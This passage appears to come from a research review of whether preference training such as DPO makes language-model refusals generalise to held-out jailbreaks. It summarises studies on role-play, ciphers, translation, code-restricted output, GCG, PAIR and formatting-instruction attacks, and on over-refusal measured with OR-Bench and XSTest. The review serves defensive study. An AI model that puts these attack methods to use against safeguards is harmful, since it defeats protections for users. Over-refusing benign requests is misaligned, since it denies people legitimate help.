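*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) introduces Egida, a dataset built from 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics. Each request appears in 20 attack styles, 18 from earlier work and two new ones generated with a language model. The test set uses only topics and styles that are absent from the training data.

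The split is a poor test of whether training protects against unseen format attacks, because the three styles closest to format attacks (LaTeX, Python and structured formatting) are all among the 11 in the training data. The nine held-out styles are a well-known role-play prompt, a scenario with a teacher, and seven variants from a family of templates called FuzzLLM. All nine appear to be mainly framing attacks. The study also reports the average over these styles, so the FuzzLLM variants make up seven-ninths of the result.

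The researchers ran the training requests through four safety-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. They paired each harmful response with a safe one from an unrelated model, then used DPO to train each model on between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs. Attack success on the test set fell by 10% to 30%, apparently in percentage points. In their summary, they report that the most successful held-out style worked around 5% of the time after training. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except on Qwen2.5 7B, which kept improving steadily. The largest run cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

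Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also varied the number of attack styles in the training data from 1 to 12. This made little difference, and the number of training pairs mattered more. If the models had learned each style separately, we would expect a wider range of styles to help much more against new ones. DPO may have taught the models something general about harmful requests, or it may only have made them more likely to refuse anything suspicious.

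The tests with harmless requests fit the first explanation for some models and the second for others. These tests used OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. Refusals stayed fairly stable on three of the four models but rose above 20% on Llama 3.1 70B, which was also the safest, with close to 4,000 pairs. The researchers then added data from other sources. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the requests in the main OR-Bench set and 70% in its harder subset, while Qwen2.5 72B remained stable.

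None of the main training pairs contained a harmless request. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against adding harmless requests because every mixture they tried made the models less safe. That advice seems risky, since a model trained only on harmful requests can do well by refusing everything. OR-Bench would miss some of this over-refusal because its requests are not written in the attack styles. We don't know how the trained models respond to harmless role-play.

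The 5% figure is also uncertain. The judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human labels 77.7% of the time, excluding responses that people marked as uncertain. People agreed with one another slightly less often, so the judge is not unusually bad, but it cannot measure a 5% rate very precisely. It was also used to help select the safe responses for training, which could bias its ratings towards models trained on those responses. A fall of 30 percentage points is probably real, but a fall of 10 is less certain.

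The second study comes closer to separating topic from attack style. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) created 43,961 prompts meant to elicit hate speech about 16 minority groups. Each prompt uses one of four strategies: role-play, breaking the request into logical steps, presenting the hate speech as an exercise in analysis, or what they call representation shifting, which includes unusual languages, JSON and leetspeak.

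One study used DPO to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The rejected responses were the model's own failures, and the preferred ones were refusals by Gemini 2.0 Flash. One run left every prompt about Native Americans out of the training data. On about 2,000 prompts about that group, the defence rate (the share of attacks that produced no harmful response) rose from 0.32 to 0.73. Another run left out the analytical exercise, the attack type the model had defended against least well, and the defence rate on it rose from 0.06 to 0.39.

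Refusals therefore carried over better to a new group than to a new strategy. The attack success rate fell by 60% for the group (from 0.68 to 0.27) and by 35% for the strategy (from 0.94 to 0.61). The judges agreed with human labels about 90% of the time, so judge error is unlikely to explain changes this large. But the held-out strategy is a framing attack that keeps the request in readable sentences and supplies an intellectual excuse for it. Representation shifting stayed in the training data, although Brito and colleagues could have held it out with the same dataset and method.

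They also acknowledge that they had no harmless control prompts. This matters because Qwen3 235B wrote all the prompts under the same instructions and all of them are harmful, so the 1B model may have learned to refuse anything that reads like them.

### Other languages and encodings

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), Hu, Datla and colleagues trained four base models in several ways and tested them on SorryBench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request and 20 ways of rewriting them. The rewrites change the writing style, add persuasion, encode the request or translate it into another language.

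Three of the training methods form a series. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 ordinary instructions. The second replaces 4,000 of these with harmful requests paired with refusals. The third keeps the same mix but adds reasoning, written by GPT-4o, that explains why each request is harmful or safe. The table also includes DPO on direct harmful requests, applied after the second method, and the paper's own method, AW-DPO, applied after the third. Each cell gives the attack success rate in English, then the average over other languages.

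| Training | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 69.8 / 64.1% | 71.1 / 64.8% | 63.9 / 43.4% | 65.7 / 47.6% |
| With refusals | 43.9 / 50.3% | 52.1 / 52.9% | 21.1 / 15.5% | 16.8 / 15.6% |
| With refusals and reasoning | 14.1 / 7.8% | 9.6 / 8.2% | 13.4 / 7.2% | 10.2 / 5.0% |
| DPO | 6.6 / 26.4% | 3.2 / 13.4% | 2.7 / 1.2% | 2.5 / 1.8% |
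| AW-DPO | 8.4 / 4.1% | 1.8 / 1.7% | 1.1 / 0.7% | 1.8 / 1.4% |

The 4,000 refusals come from an English dataset, so comparing the first two rows shows whether refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. They carried over almost completely on the two Llama 3 models. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding refusals cut harmful responses by 74% in English and 67% in other languages. They carried over less well on Llama 2 7B, where the cuts were 37% and 22%, and Mistral 7B had a similar gap. The Llama 3 models are newer and may represent a sentence and its translation more similarly, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

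DPO led to far fewer harmful responses in English than training on refusals alone, but the two older models still had a clear gap between English and translated requests. After DPO, Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 6.6% of the English requests and 26.4% of the translated ones. Its rate also varied a lot between languages, so it must have been much higher than average in some of them. Preference-based training evidently does not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests in every language, even when its harmful response rate in English is low.

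The results on encoded requests are almost no evidence of whether training protects against encodings, although Hu and colleagues report attack success rates near zero for their method. The base models had no safety training and gave harmful responses to 70–78% of plain requests but only 0.3–4.1% of encoded ones, so they must mostly have failed to decode the encodings. Training cannot reduce the success rate much when it starts at 0.3%. On Llama 3.1 8B, AW-DPO ended at 0.1% and DPO at 0%.

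In a few cases, safety training raised the rate of responses judged harmful. Adding refusals to Mistral 7B's training data raised its rate from 2.9% to 10.9%, and adding reasoning to the refusals raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 0.1% to 6.0%. In both cases, the spread across encodings was larger than the average rate, so one encoding probably accounts for most of the rise. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped Llama decode that encoding, or the judge might have mistaken garbled text for harmful content.

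Persuasion left more room for improvement, but still not much. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 13.9% before fine-tuning, 3.0% after fine-tuning on refusals, 4.0% after fine-tuning on refusals with reasoning, and 0.6% after AW-DPO. Adding reasoning to the refusals did not help, although it had for the languages.

SorryBench contains no harmless requests in the other languages, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better judgement. Adding reasoning to the ordinary instructions, without including any refusals, cut Llama 2 7B's rate in other languages from 64.1% to 30.1%. Some of that drop may reflect the safety reasoning attached to harmless examples, and some may mean that the model got worse at answering in those languages. The only test of general ability was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, which would not reveal worse answers in those languages or over-refusal.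 The published table also gives Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B the same MMLU score (41.45%) and spread (12.55%) after DPO, which suggests that at least one model's figures were copied in error.

### What reasoning adds

Hu and colleagues tested whether ordinary refusals involve reasoning. They identified the attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens, whose activity best predicted whether an answer to a common-sense question was right. They then switched off the top 10% of these heads in the first 11 layers. Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy on the questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but the share of its responses to harmful requests that were safe fell only from 100% to 99.6%.

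The experiment supports the claim that refusing a plainly worded harmful request takes little reasoning. For example, a model may not need to reason about a request that openly mentions a bomb. The researchers conclude more broadly that current safety training is superficial, but they did not repeat the test on disguised requests, where reasoning would presumably matter more.

Wang and colleagues' method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, trains the model in this kind of reasoning. They gave GPT-4o harmful requests along with written guidelines, which instructed it to work through each request in steps, reflect on the steps, score their safety from 0 to 1, and base its final answer on the score. They kept only responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then removed the guidelines from the prompt before training, so the trained model has to produce the reasoning without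 them.

This cut the success rate of every held-out attack, in several cases from around half to almost zero (see the first table in this section). Both versions used the same harmful requests, so the gain must come from the new responses. To see which part mattered, Wang and colleagues trained three variants of the 8B model on the smaller dataset.

| Responses in training | Jailbreak Chat | Self Cipher |
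|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning in steps | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| Reasoning and reflection with a score | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Reasoning, reflection, and an answer based on the score | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Reasoning in steps almost eliminated successful Self Cipher attacks but barely reduced those from Jailbreak Chat. In one example, the model that reasoned and reflected gave its own draft a safety score of 0, the worst possible, and then complied anyway. This mostly stopped only when the training data tied the answer to the score. Similarly, research on model internals found that a signal of harmfulness can be present without leading to a refusal. Reasoning may help a model notice harm, but the model also has to learn to act on it.

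PAIR still succeeded 68% of the time on the 8B model and 58% on the 70B model. After reading the successful attacks, Wang and colleagues put a new guideline about fictional roles before each query. The rates fell to 14% and 4%, but the guideline made no difference to the 8B model trained only on refusals. This shows that the reasoning models can use new guidelines well, but PAIR was no longer a held-out attack once the researchers had written a guideline against it.

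Reasoning is not the only way to get such gains. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to Llama 3 8B Instruct, where it reduced the success rate of past-tense attacks from 21% to 6% but that of persuasion attacks only from 32% to 26%. Against two released versions of the same model, trained with representation rerouting and latent adversarial training, past-tense attacks succeeded 2% of the time and persuasion attacks 4% or less. These two training methods act on a model's internal activity and involve no written reasoning. The training data differed, so the comparison isn't strict, but it gives little support to the idea that reasoning is essential.

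AW-DPO combines reasoning with preference-based training. Hu and colleagues noticed that in about 15% of failures after supervised training, the model reasoned correctly but gave an unsafe answer, or reasoned badly but gave a safe one. Ordinary DPO treats the whole response as one unit, so it cannot direct the correction at the faulty part. AW-DPO calculates one DPO loss over the tokens of the reasoning, $\mathcal{L}_r$, and another over the final answer, $\mathcal{L}_a$, and combines them:

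$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AW}} = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_r + \frac{d_a}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_a.$$

Here $d_r$ is the difference in harmfulness between the reasoning in the two responses of a pair, and $d_a$ is the difference between their answers, with harmfulness scored by GPT-4o. If the reasoning differs by 0.2 and the answer by 0.6, the reasoning gets a quarter of the weight and the answer three-quarters.

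The DPO and AW-DPO rows in the language table do not show the effect of this change, because the DPO models had no reasoning and learned from pairs about direct harmful requests, while the AW-DPO models learned from complex jailbreak prompts. Those prompts come from a large public collection, and Hu and colleagues do not report checking it for encodings or translations, so the attack types were not strictly held out. In a separate comparison on identical data, AW-DPO did better than DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, but both rates must have been low enough that the difference was small.

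In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, its own version of safety reasoning, which it used to teach o1 the text of its safety rules. Structured attacks still often succeeded against o1 in the StructTransform experiments, so reasoning about safety evidently did not make the model robust to changes in format, though it may have made it safer.

### Preference pairs in code

One training experiment isolates output format rather than input format. Developers often restrict a model's output to valid program code. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) found in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that this restriction also blocks refusals written in ordinary language.

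The CodeShield experiment tested the suspicion that safety training had covered only refusals in prose. It compared two kinds of preference data for the same 2,000 harmful coding requests. Safe-DPO ranks a refusal in prose above harmful code. CodeShield adds harmless, unrelated code between the two. With five harmless snippets for each request, this gives 20,000 pairs. Both versions use the standard DPO loss. The table shows attack success on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, averaged over two test sets.

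| Training | Free output | Output restricted to code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4% | 83.1% |
| Safe-DPO (refusals in prose) | 5.4% | 77.4% |
| CodeShield (refusals and harmless code) | 2.1% | 5.6% |

On the same set of requests, Safe-DPO removed four-fifths of the harmful responses when the model could write freely, but only about 7% when it had to write code. This is probably the clearest evidence in this section that preference-based training can fail to carry over to a new format.

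To see why this can happen, suppose that after Safe-DPO a model refuses 95% of the time, writes harmful code 4% of the time and writes harmless code 1% of the time. If it can no longer refuse, 80% of its responses will be harmful code. (Real systems apply the restriction token by token, so the numbers would differ.) The pairs in Safe-DPO never compare harmful code with harmless code, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to change that ratio. CodeShield includes this comparison.

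The researchers sampled the harmless code snippets at random from a large public collection. Training on a single safe reply, such as an empty program, would have been simpler, but they wanted behaviour that did not depend on one fixed pattern. They report only a small loss of performance on ordinary programming tasks.

This is limited evidence about attacks on input, for two reasons. First, a model that receives a harmful request in JSON can still refuse in plain words, whereas here it cannot. Second, CodeShield's training data includes code, so its result shows that a developer can fix a gap after finding it, not that the training generalises to a held-out format. Only the Safe-DPO row tests a held-out format, and the model failed that test.

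### Changing only the loss

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with five different losses on the same 20,000 preference pairs, half about harmful requests and half about harmless ones. The tests included GCG, which appends an optimised string, and PAIR. Neither attack appeared in training.

Their own loss, B-DPO, tries to stop a model from fitting one response in a pair much more than the other. It measures how much reading the request reduces the model's uncertainty about each response, a quantity called mutual information. Write $I_w$ for the preferred response and $I_l$ for the rejected one. B-DPO multiplies the two terms inside the DPO loss by

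$$\lambda_w = \frac{2 I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}} \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_l = \frac{2 I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment and equals 1.5 in the main experiments. If $I_w$ is twice $I_l$, the preferred response gets a weight of about 0.52 and the rejected one 1.48. A further factor keeps the overall size of each update close to that of DPO.

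The study reports the share of safe responses. The table converts this to attack success, with GCG first in each cell and PAIR second.

| Loss | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 2.6 / 42% | 23.0 / 68% | 24.7 / 56% |
| DPO | 6.5 / 24% | 34.8 / 28% | 9.5 / 44% |
| CPO | 10.9 / 40% | 50.7 / 80% | 83.2 / 58% |
| SimPO | 15.0 / 48% | 25.3 / 88% | 36.2 / 48% |
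| SafeDPO | 9.1 / 32% | 53.3 / 22% | 20.8 / 48% |
| B-DPO | 1.4 / 20% | 18.2 / 20% | 9.1 / 42% |

CPO, SimPO and SafeDPO are other variants of DPO. When Mistral 7B was trained on the same preference pairs with different losses, the PAIR attack's success rate ranged from 20% to 88%. But the largest differences come from losses that did badly, and some of those may have needed different settings, since all the losses shared one learning rate per model.

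B-DPO beat ordinary DPO in all six comparisons, mostly by a small margin. The PAIR test used 50 requests, and B-DPO's advantage there was one request on Vicuna, two on Qwen2 and four on Mistral. Ordinary DPO greatly reduced PAIR's success on Qwen2 and Mistral but made both models more vulnerable to GCG than they had been before, so improvement against one held-out attack is weak evidence of improvement against another.

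### Loss, data or reasoning

The table below collects the held-out results. For the DPO rows, the starting point is the original model. For the reasoning rows, it is the same model trained on refusals alone, and for the B-DPO row, it is the model trained with ordinary DPO.

| Study | Training | Model size | Held-out type | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | DPO on 11 attack styles | 7B to 72B | Nine framings, on new topics | Down by 10–30 points |
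| Brito and colleagues | DPO | 1B | Demographic group (topic) | 68% to 27% |
| Brito and colleagues | DPO | 1B | Analytical exercise (framing) | 94% to 61% |
| Wang and colleagues | Supervised, with reasoning | 8B | Past tense (wording) | 50% to 17% |
| Wang and colleagues | Supervised, with reasoning | 8B | Persuasion (framing) | 92% to 44% |
| Hu and colleagues | Supervised, with reasoning | 7B (Mistral) | Other languages (borderline format) | 53% to 8% |
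| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | B-DPO | 7B (Mistral) | PAIR (framing) | 28% to 20% |
| Zhang, Lu and Li | DPO with refusals in prose | 7B | Output in code (format) | 83% to 77% |

Improving the loss seems to bring the smallest gains. B-DPO improved on DPO by a few points in most comparisons, and DOOR, the replacement loss discussed earlier, barely changed the multi-turn results. However, a poor loss can do a lot of harm.

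There is stronger evidence that reasoning helps. Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both kept the harmful training requests the same and changed only the responses, and attack success fell sharply on reworded, reframed and translated requests, all of which the model can still read. Reasoning can't help if the model doesn't understand what a string means. A model that can decode the string still has to apply its reasoning to the decoded text, and neither study properly tested whether it does.

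In a controlled comparison, training on data in the attack's format had the largest effect. With the same loss, model and requests, adding preference pairs written in code cut the attack success rate under restricted output from 77% to 6%. SafeStyle's results with refusals in matching styles also support this approach. However, it works only for formats that a developer has thought of. Only one experiment strictly tested a new format, using a model that had learned to refuse only in prose, and it showed the smallest proportional improvement in the table. No experiment here held out a cipher or a data format that the model could read in the input.

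## Comparisons of models before and after preference training

A few developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, from each stage of training. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also releases the training data, are the most useful for this comparison. Researchers can send the same request to the checkpoints saved after SFT and after DPO, and to the final model, which has also gone through reinforcement learning. If the SFT checkpoint refuses and the DPO checkpoint complies, the change happened during DPO.

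Each training stage changes the data and settings as well as the loss, so knowing the stage at which a model changed does not identify the cause. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which uses OLMo 2 checkpoints to study a different question, describes such comparisons as observational for this reason. Showing that the preference data caused a change requires altering that data and retraining the model.

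Preference training does not always make a model safer, even on general safety benchmarks. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which comes in an Instruct version and a Think version that reasons before it answers. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on two benchmarks.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
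| Pretrained base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement happened by the end of SFT. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both versions, and later reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench.

Overall rates like these can hide a weakness that appears in only one input format. Ai2's own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists safety scores by training stage, but its main safety average combines refusals, known jailbreaks, social bias and hazardous knowledge.

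### A harmless instruction that weakened refusals

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that adding a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit or a demand for formal English, sometimes made OLMo 2's DPO checkpoint comply with a harmful request that it otherwise refused. The SFT checkpoint, from before preference training, refused with or without the instruction. In their main example, the user asked for something hurtful to yell at their parents, and the DPO checkpoint complied about 7% of the time when the message also set a 50-word limit.

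This is a borderline format attack, like the list instructions in the SafeStyle experiments. People often add such instructions, so users could trigger the behaviour without intending an attack.

The main test used 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations, each containing a harmful request and a formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 responses to each prompt, and GPT-5-mini rated them for harm from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. For the 7B model, the SFT checkpoint's rate of harmful responses stayed near zero with or without the formatting instruction, while the DPO checkpoint's rate was low without it and 7.63% with it. The 32B model showed the same pattern more strongly, and 25% of its responses were harmful when the instruction was present.

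Judge error is unlikely to explain this. A human annotator checked 250 responses the judge had labeled harmful and 250 it had labeled clean, and agreed with 90.6% of the labels. Even if every disagreement were a false alarm, about four in five of the flagged responses would still be harmful. However, the published examples are mild, mostly insults and angry remarks, and the rate could be quite different for requests about weapons.

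DPO also lowered the 7B model's refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, from 14.4% after SFT to 6.8%. A general drop in caution may therefore explain some of the new compliance, but it cannot explain all of it, because the model still refused harmful requests that came without the formatting instruction.

### Tracing the behaviour to preference pairs

Ai2 generated OLMo 2's 378,341 preference pairs largely automatically. For each prompt, it sampled responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and another, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

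Xiao and Aranguri looked for pairs that would push the model in the same direction as the unwanted change. Write $\bar a(x, y)$ for the SFT checkpoint's internal activity at one layer, averaged over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$. If the two checkpoints respond differently to a prompt, the change in behaviour is

$$v_b = \bar a(x, y_{\mathrm{DPO}}) - \bar a(x, y_{\mathrm{SFT}}).$$

For a training pair $d$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the corresponding vector is

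$$v_d = \bar a(x_d, y_w) - \bar a(x_d, y_l).$$

The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between these vectors,

$$\frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The researchers averaged $v_b$ over 150 prompts that drew a harmful response only from the DPO checkpoint, and only with a formatting instruction. To check whether this average captured the behaviour, they added it to the SFT checkpoint's internal activity. Harmful responses rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and barely changed on requests without one.

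Xiao and Aranguri then ranked all the training pairs by their scores. In the top-ranked pairs, the prompt was a harmful request, the preferred response complied and the rejected response refused. DPO on such a pair trains the model not to refuse. They call these pairs mislabelled, but some of the labels are debatable. In one published example, the prompt asks for a medieval-sounding insult and the preferred response calls the target "dumber than a turnip", which many people would prefer to a refusal.

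To test whether these pairs caused the behaviour, the researchers removed pairs from the data or swapped the preferred and rejected responses, then repeated the DPO training from the SFT checkpoint. The table gives the rate of harmful responses on the 120 prompts, which was 7.63% with the original data.

| Change to the data | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove top-ranked pairs | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
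| Remove random pairs | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Swap top-ranked pairs | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Swap random pairs | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |

Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the rate by 63%, while removing the same number of random pairs made little difference. This is good evidence that the preference data caused much of the behaviour, because the starting checkpoint and the loss function stayed the same.

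Swapping the 30,000 top-ranked pairs cut the rate by 78%. This figure is harder to interpret because swapping random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, perhaps by weakening everything that DPO teaches. Small differences in the table don't mean much, since removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, a wider spread than one would expect from the published margins of error (about half a point or less).

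Removing the pairs had little downside. The model's accuracy on school maths problems was 72.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original DPO model, and it refused 9.2% of the XSTest questions. Swapping the pairs lowered maths accuracy to 68.2% and raised XSTest refusals to 11.2%, closer to the SFT checkpoint's refusal rate.

A developer could find many of these pairs without looking inside the model. Xiao and Aranguri also had a language model rate the toxicity of both responses in each pair, then ranked the pairs by the difference. Removing the top 3,000 pairs cut the harmful rate to 3.48%, lower than their own method achieved with the same number. Their method cost less ($30 compared with $500) and did better with 30,000 pairs.

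It is less clear why the model needs a formatting instruction before it complies. GPT-4o may have rewarded responses for meeting explicit constraints, which refusals rarely do, so compliance would have won more often on prompts that contained them. The study does not settle this. When the researchers added instruction-following to the toxicity ranking, the result improved in three of six comparisons and worsened in the other three.

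The same search on OLMo 3 7B found a group of harmful role-play prompts. The SFT checkpoint gave harmful responses to these prompts 39.3% of the time, and the DPO checkpoint did so 70.0% of the time. But the search looks for prompts on which DPO changed the response, so these figures probably overstate DPO's effect on role-play in general.

### Harmless examples earlier in the conversation

DPO had a better effect in a study of a later model, OLMo 3.1 32B. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) placed demonstrations before a harmful request. A demonstration is an earlier turn in which the assistant appears to have answered a request. Earlier work had shown that many harmful demonstrations can lead a model to comply. Dai and Patel tested whether harmless ones, such as answers to everyday questions, add to the effect.

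Adding harmless demonstrations is closer to a change of format than most multi-turn attacks are, because it leaves the final request unchanged and gives no reason to comply with it. However, the conversations in the main analysis also contained 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations, so harmless ones alone could have a different effect.

The test used 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random selections of demonstrations. A classifier called WildGuard labelled the responses, and anything other than a refusal counted as compliance. Dai and Patel then fitted this equation to the results for each checkpoint:

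$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1).$$

- $P$ is the probability that the model complies, so $P/(1-P)$ is the odds of compliance.
- $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless (benign) demonstrations.
- $\beta_0$ sets the level of compliance when there are no demonstrations.
- $\beta_1$ measures the effect of harmful demonstrations.
- $\beta_2$ measures the effect of harmless ones. If it is positive, they make compliance with the harmful request more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

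Because the equation uses logarithms, each extra demonstration matters less than the one before. The last column of the table uses the equation to estimate the effect of adding 31 harmless demonstrations in a hypothetical case where the model complies 30% of the time without them.

| OLMo 3.1 32B checkpoint | β₂ | Compliance, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | +0.0919 | 37% |
| After DPO | −0.0114 | 29% |
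| Final, after reinforcement learning | −0.0118 | 29% |

After SFT, examples of ordinary helpfulness made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, and after DPO they did not. The last two coefficients are not statistically different from zero, which could reflect a lack of data. But the published p-value for the DPO checkpoint implies a 95% range of about −0.026 to +0.003, far below the SFT value. This calculation treats about 42,000 responses as independent although the same requests recur, so the true range may be somewhat different.

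Even after DPO, the final model complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations grew. Compliance was also about 13 percentage points higher when the harmful demonstrations came last than when they came first. The regression used only conversations with the harmless demonstrations first and the harmful ones last, so β₂ might differ for another order.

A β₂ near zero is not typical of safety-trained models either. Dai and Patel found that harmless demonstrations made compliance less likely in Llama 3.1 8B (β₂ = −0.178) and Gemma 4 31B (β₂ = −0.201), while GPT-OSS-20B had a β₂ of +0.032. They could identify the training stage at which the change occurred only for OLMo, because most developers do not release intermediate checkpoints. They also did not retrain the model with different pairs, so the cause could be the DPO loss, the content of the pairs or something else about that stage.

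The findings on OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.1 are compatible because they come from different tests on models with different training data. OLMo 3.1 may still be vulnerable to formatting instructions, and DPO may have made OLMo 2 less sensitive to harmless demonstrations.

### Optimised nonsense strings

Another approach is to compare finished models from different developers, grouped by how they learned to refuse. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) did this in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* using GCG, an attack that searches for a string to add to a request. GCG tests whether models still refuse when the text around a request changes.

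The preference-trained group contained two Gemma, two Llama 2 Chat and two Starling models. The other group, which had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone, included Vicuna, Koala and several models the researchers trained themselves. The researchers optimised each string on 25 harmful requests and measured how much it raised the attack success rate.

After 100 steps of the search, the rate had not risen on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling 7B β, but it had risen by 40 percentage points or more on the fine-tuned models. Strings optimised directly on Llama 2 13B Chat for up to 24 hours raised its rate by only 4 points on average, which is one request out of 25.

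A model's refusals of plain harmful requests are weak evidence that it will resist attacks, as one of the fine-tuned models shows. Meade and colleagues trained the Llama 2 7B base model to imitate responses from Llama 2 7B Chat. On average over five sets of plain harmful requests, the resulting model gave fewer harmful responses than Starling 7B β. But GCG broke it within the first 100 steps, so it evidently did not acquire Chat's robustness by imitating its responses.

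Preference training did not necessarily cause the robustness, because the groups also differ in developer, data and effort. Meta and Google had far more safety data than the developers of Vicuna or Koala, and several of the preference-trained models had been through extensive red-teaming, in which people search for attacks so that the developer can train against them.

Meade and colleagues included one pair of models without most of these differences. They trained two copies of a 1.3B model on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other with DPO. GCG broke both copies about equally fast and equally often. The researchers suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work properly. That is possible, but in Zhao, Cai and colleagues' comparison of training losses, SFT and DPO also protected the much larger Llama 3 8B about equally well against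 GCG. The large gap between the groups is therefore weak evidence that preference training itself protects models.

### Why the contents of the pairs matter

The contents of the preference pairs explain these mixed results better than any general effect of preference training. Training on pairs that prefer refusals can strengthen a model's refusals. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used three base models to compare DPO with methods that adjust a model's internal activity. DPO gave the lowest attack success rates against two jailbreak prompts, both framing attacks. Its rates were still the lowest after further fine-tuning on harmless data, but its average attack success rate rose the most, by 27 percentage points.

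Preference pairs unrelated to safety can weaken refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, taught it to refuse through SFT, then applied DPO with 60,000 pairs about general helpfulness. Refusals of plain harmful requests fell by an average of 32 percentage points over three test sets. In another version, the last part of pretraining used text about harmful scenarios and safety instead of ordinary web pages. After SFT, that model refused no more often than the first, but DPO then reduced its refusals by only 24 points.

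Training signals other than preferences can also reduce refusals. When Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, refusals fell by 17 points in the first version and 6 in the second. These figures measure refusals rather than harm, and a harm classifier showed little difference between the two versions. Still, a developer who tests refusals only after SFT could miss a large change in the next stage, even if that stage is unrelated to safety.

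The effect of a given set of pairs on specific attacks may also vary between models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 models with 1 billion parameters the same SFT and DPO recipe and sent each 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The correlation between two models' success rates for each prompt was 0.984 when the models shared a pretraining run, but 0.811 when their pretraining runs differed only in random seed. When one attack template succeeded 10–20 percentage points more often than another on one model, the order was reversed 25% of the time on a model from a different pretraining run on the same data.

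The SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model share a pretraining run, so comparing them avoids this problem. But a second pretraining run might have produced a model weak to different attacks. The OLMo 2 result is better supported in this respect because it appeared in both the 7B and 32B models, which Ai2 pretrained separately. The OLMo 3.1 result comes from a single 32B model.

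## Benchmarks and red-team campaigns on models of 2026

Most of the models in the experiments so far date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small. Companies have since released much stronger models and have had more time to train them against published attacks. Two large tests from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well this training has worked. In one, encodings, ciphers and role-play almost never succeeded against Anthropic's Claude models. In the other, which used open-weight models, role-play and attacks that wrap a request in some structure each drew unsafe responses about a third of the time.

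### Fixed transformations against Claude

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Claude models through a hosted service: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four kinds of attack:

- **Fixed transformations.** There are six: Base64, character ciphers, splitting the request into pieces, placing examples in front of it, role-play, and presenting it as an encyclopedia article.
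- **Persuasion.** An attacker model rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback from the target.
- **PAIR.** This is the adaptive attack from the training experiments, run here for up to 12 rounds.
- **Tree search.** The attacker model develops several prompts side by side, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. This method is called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP).

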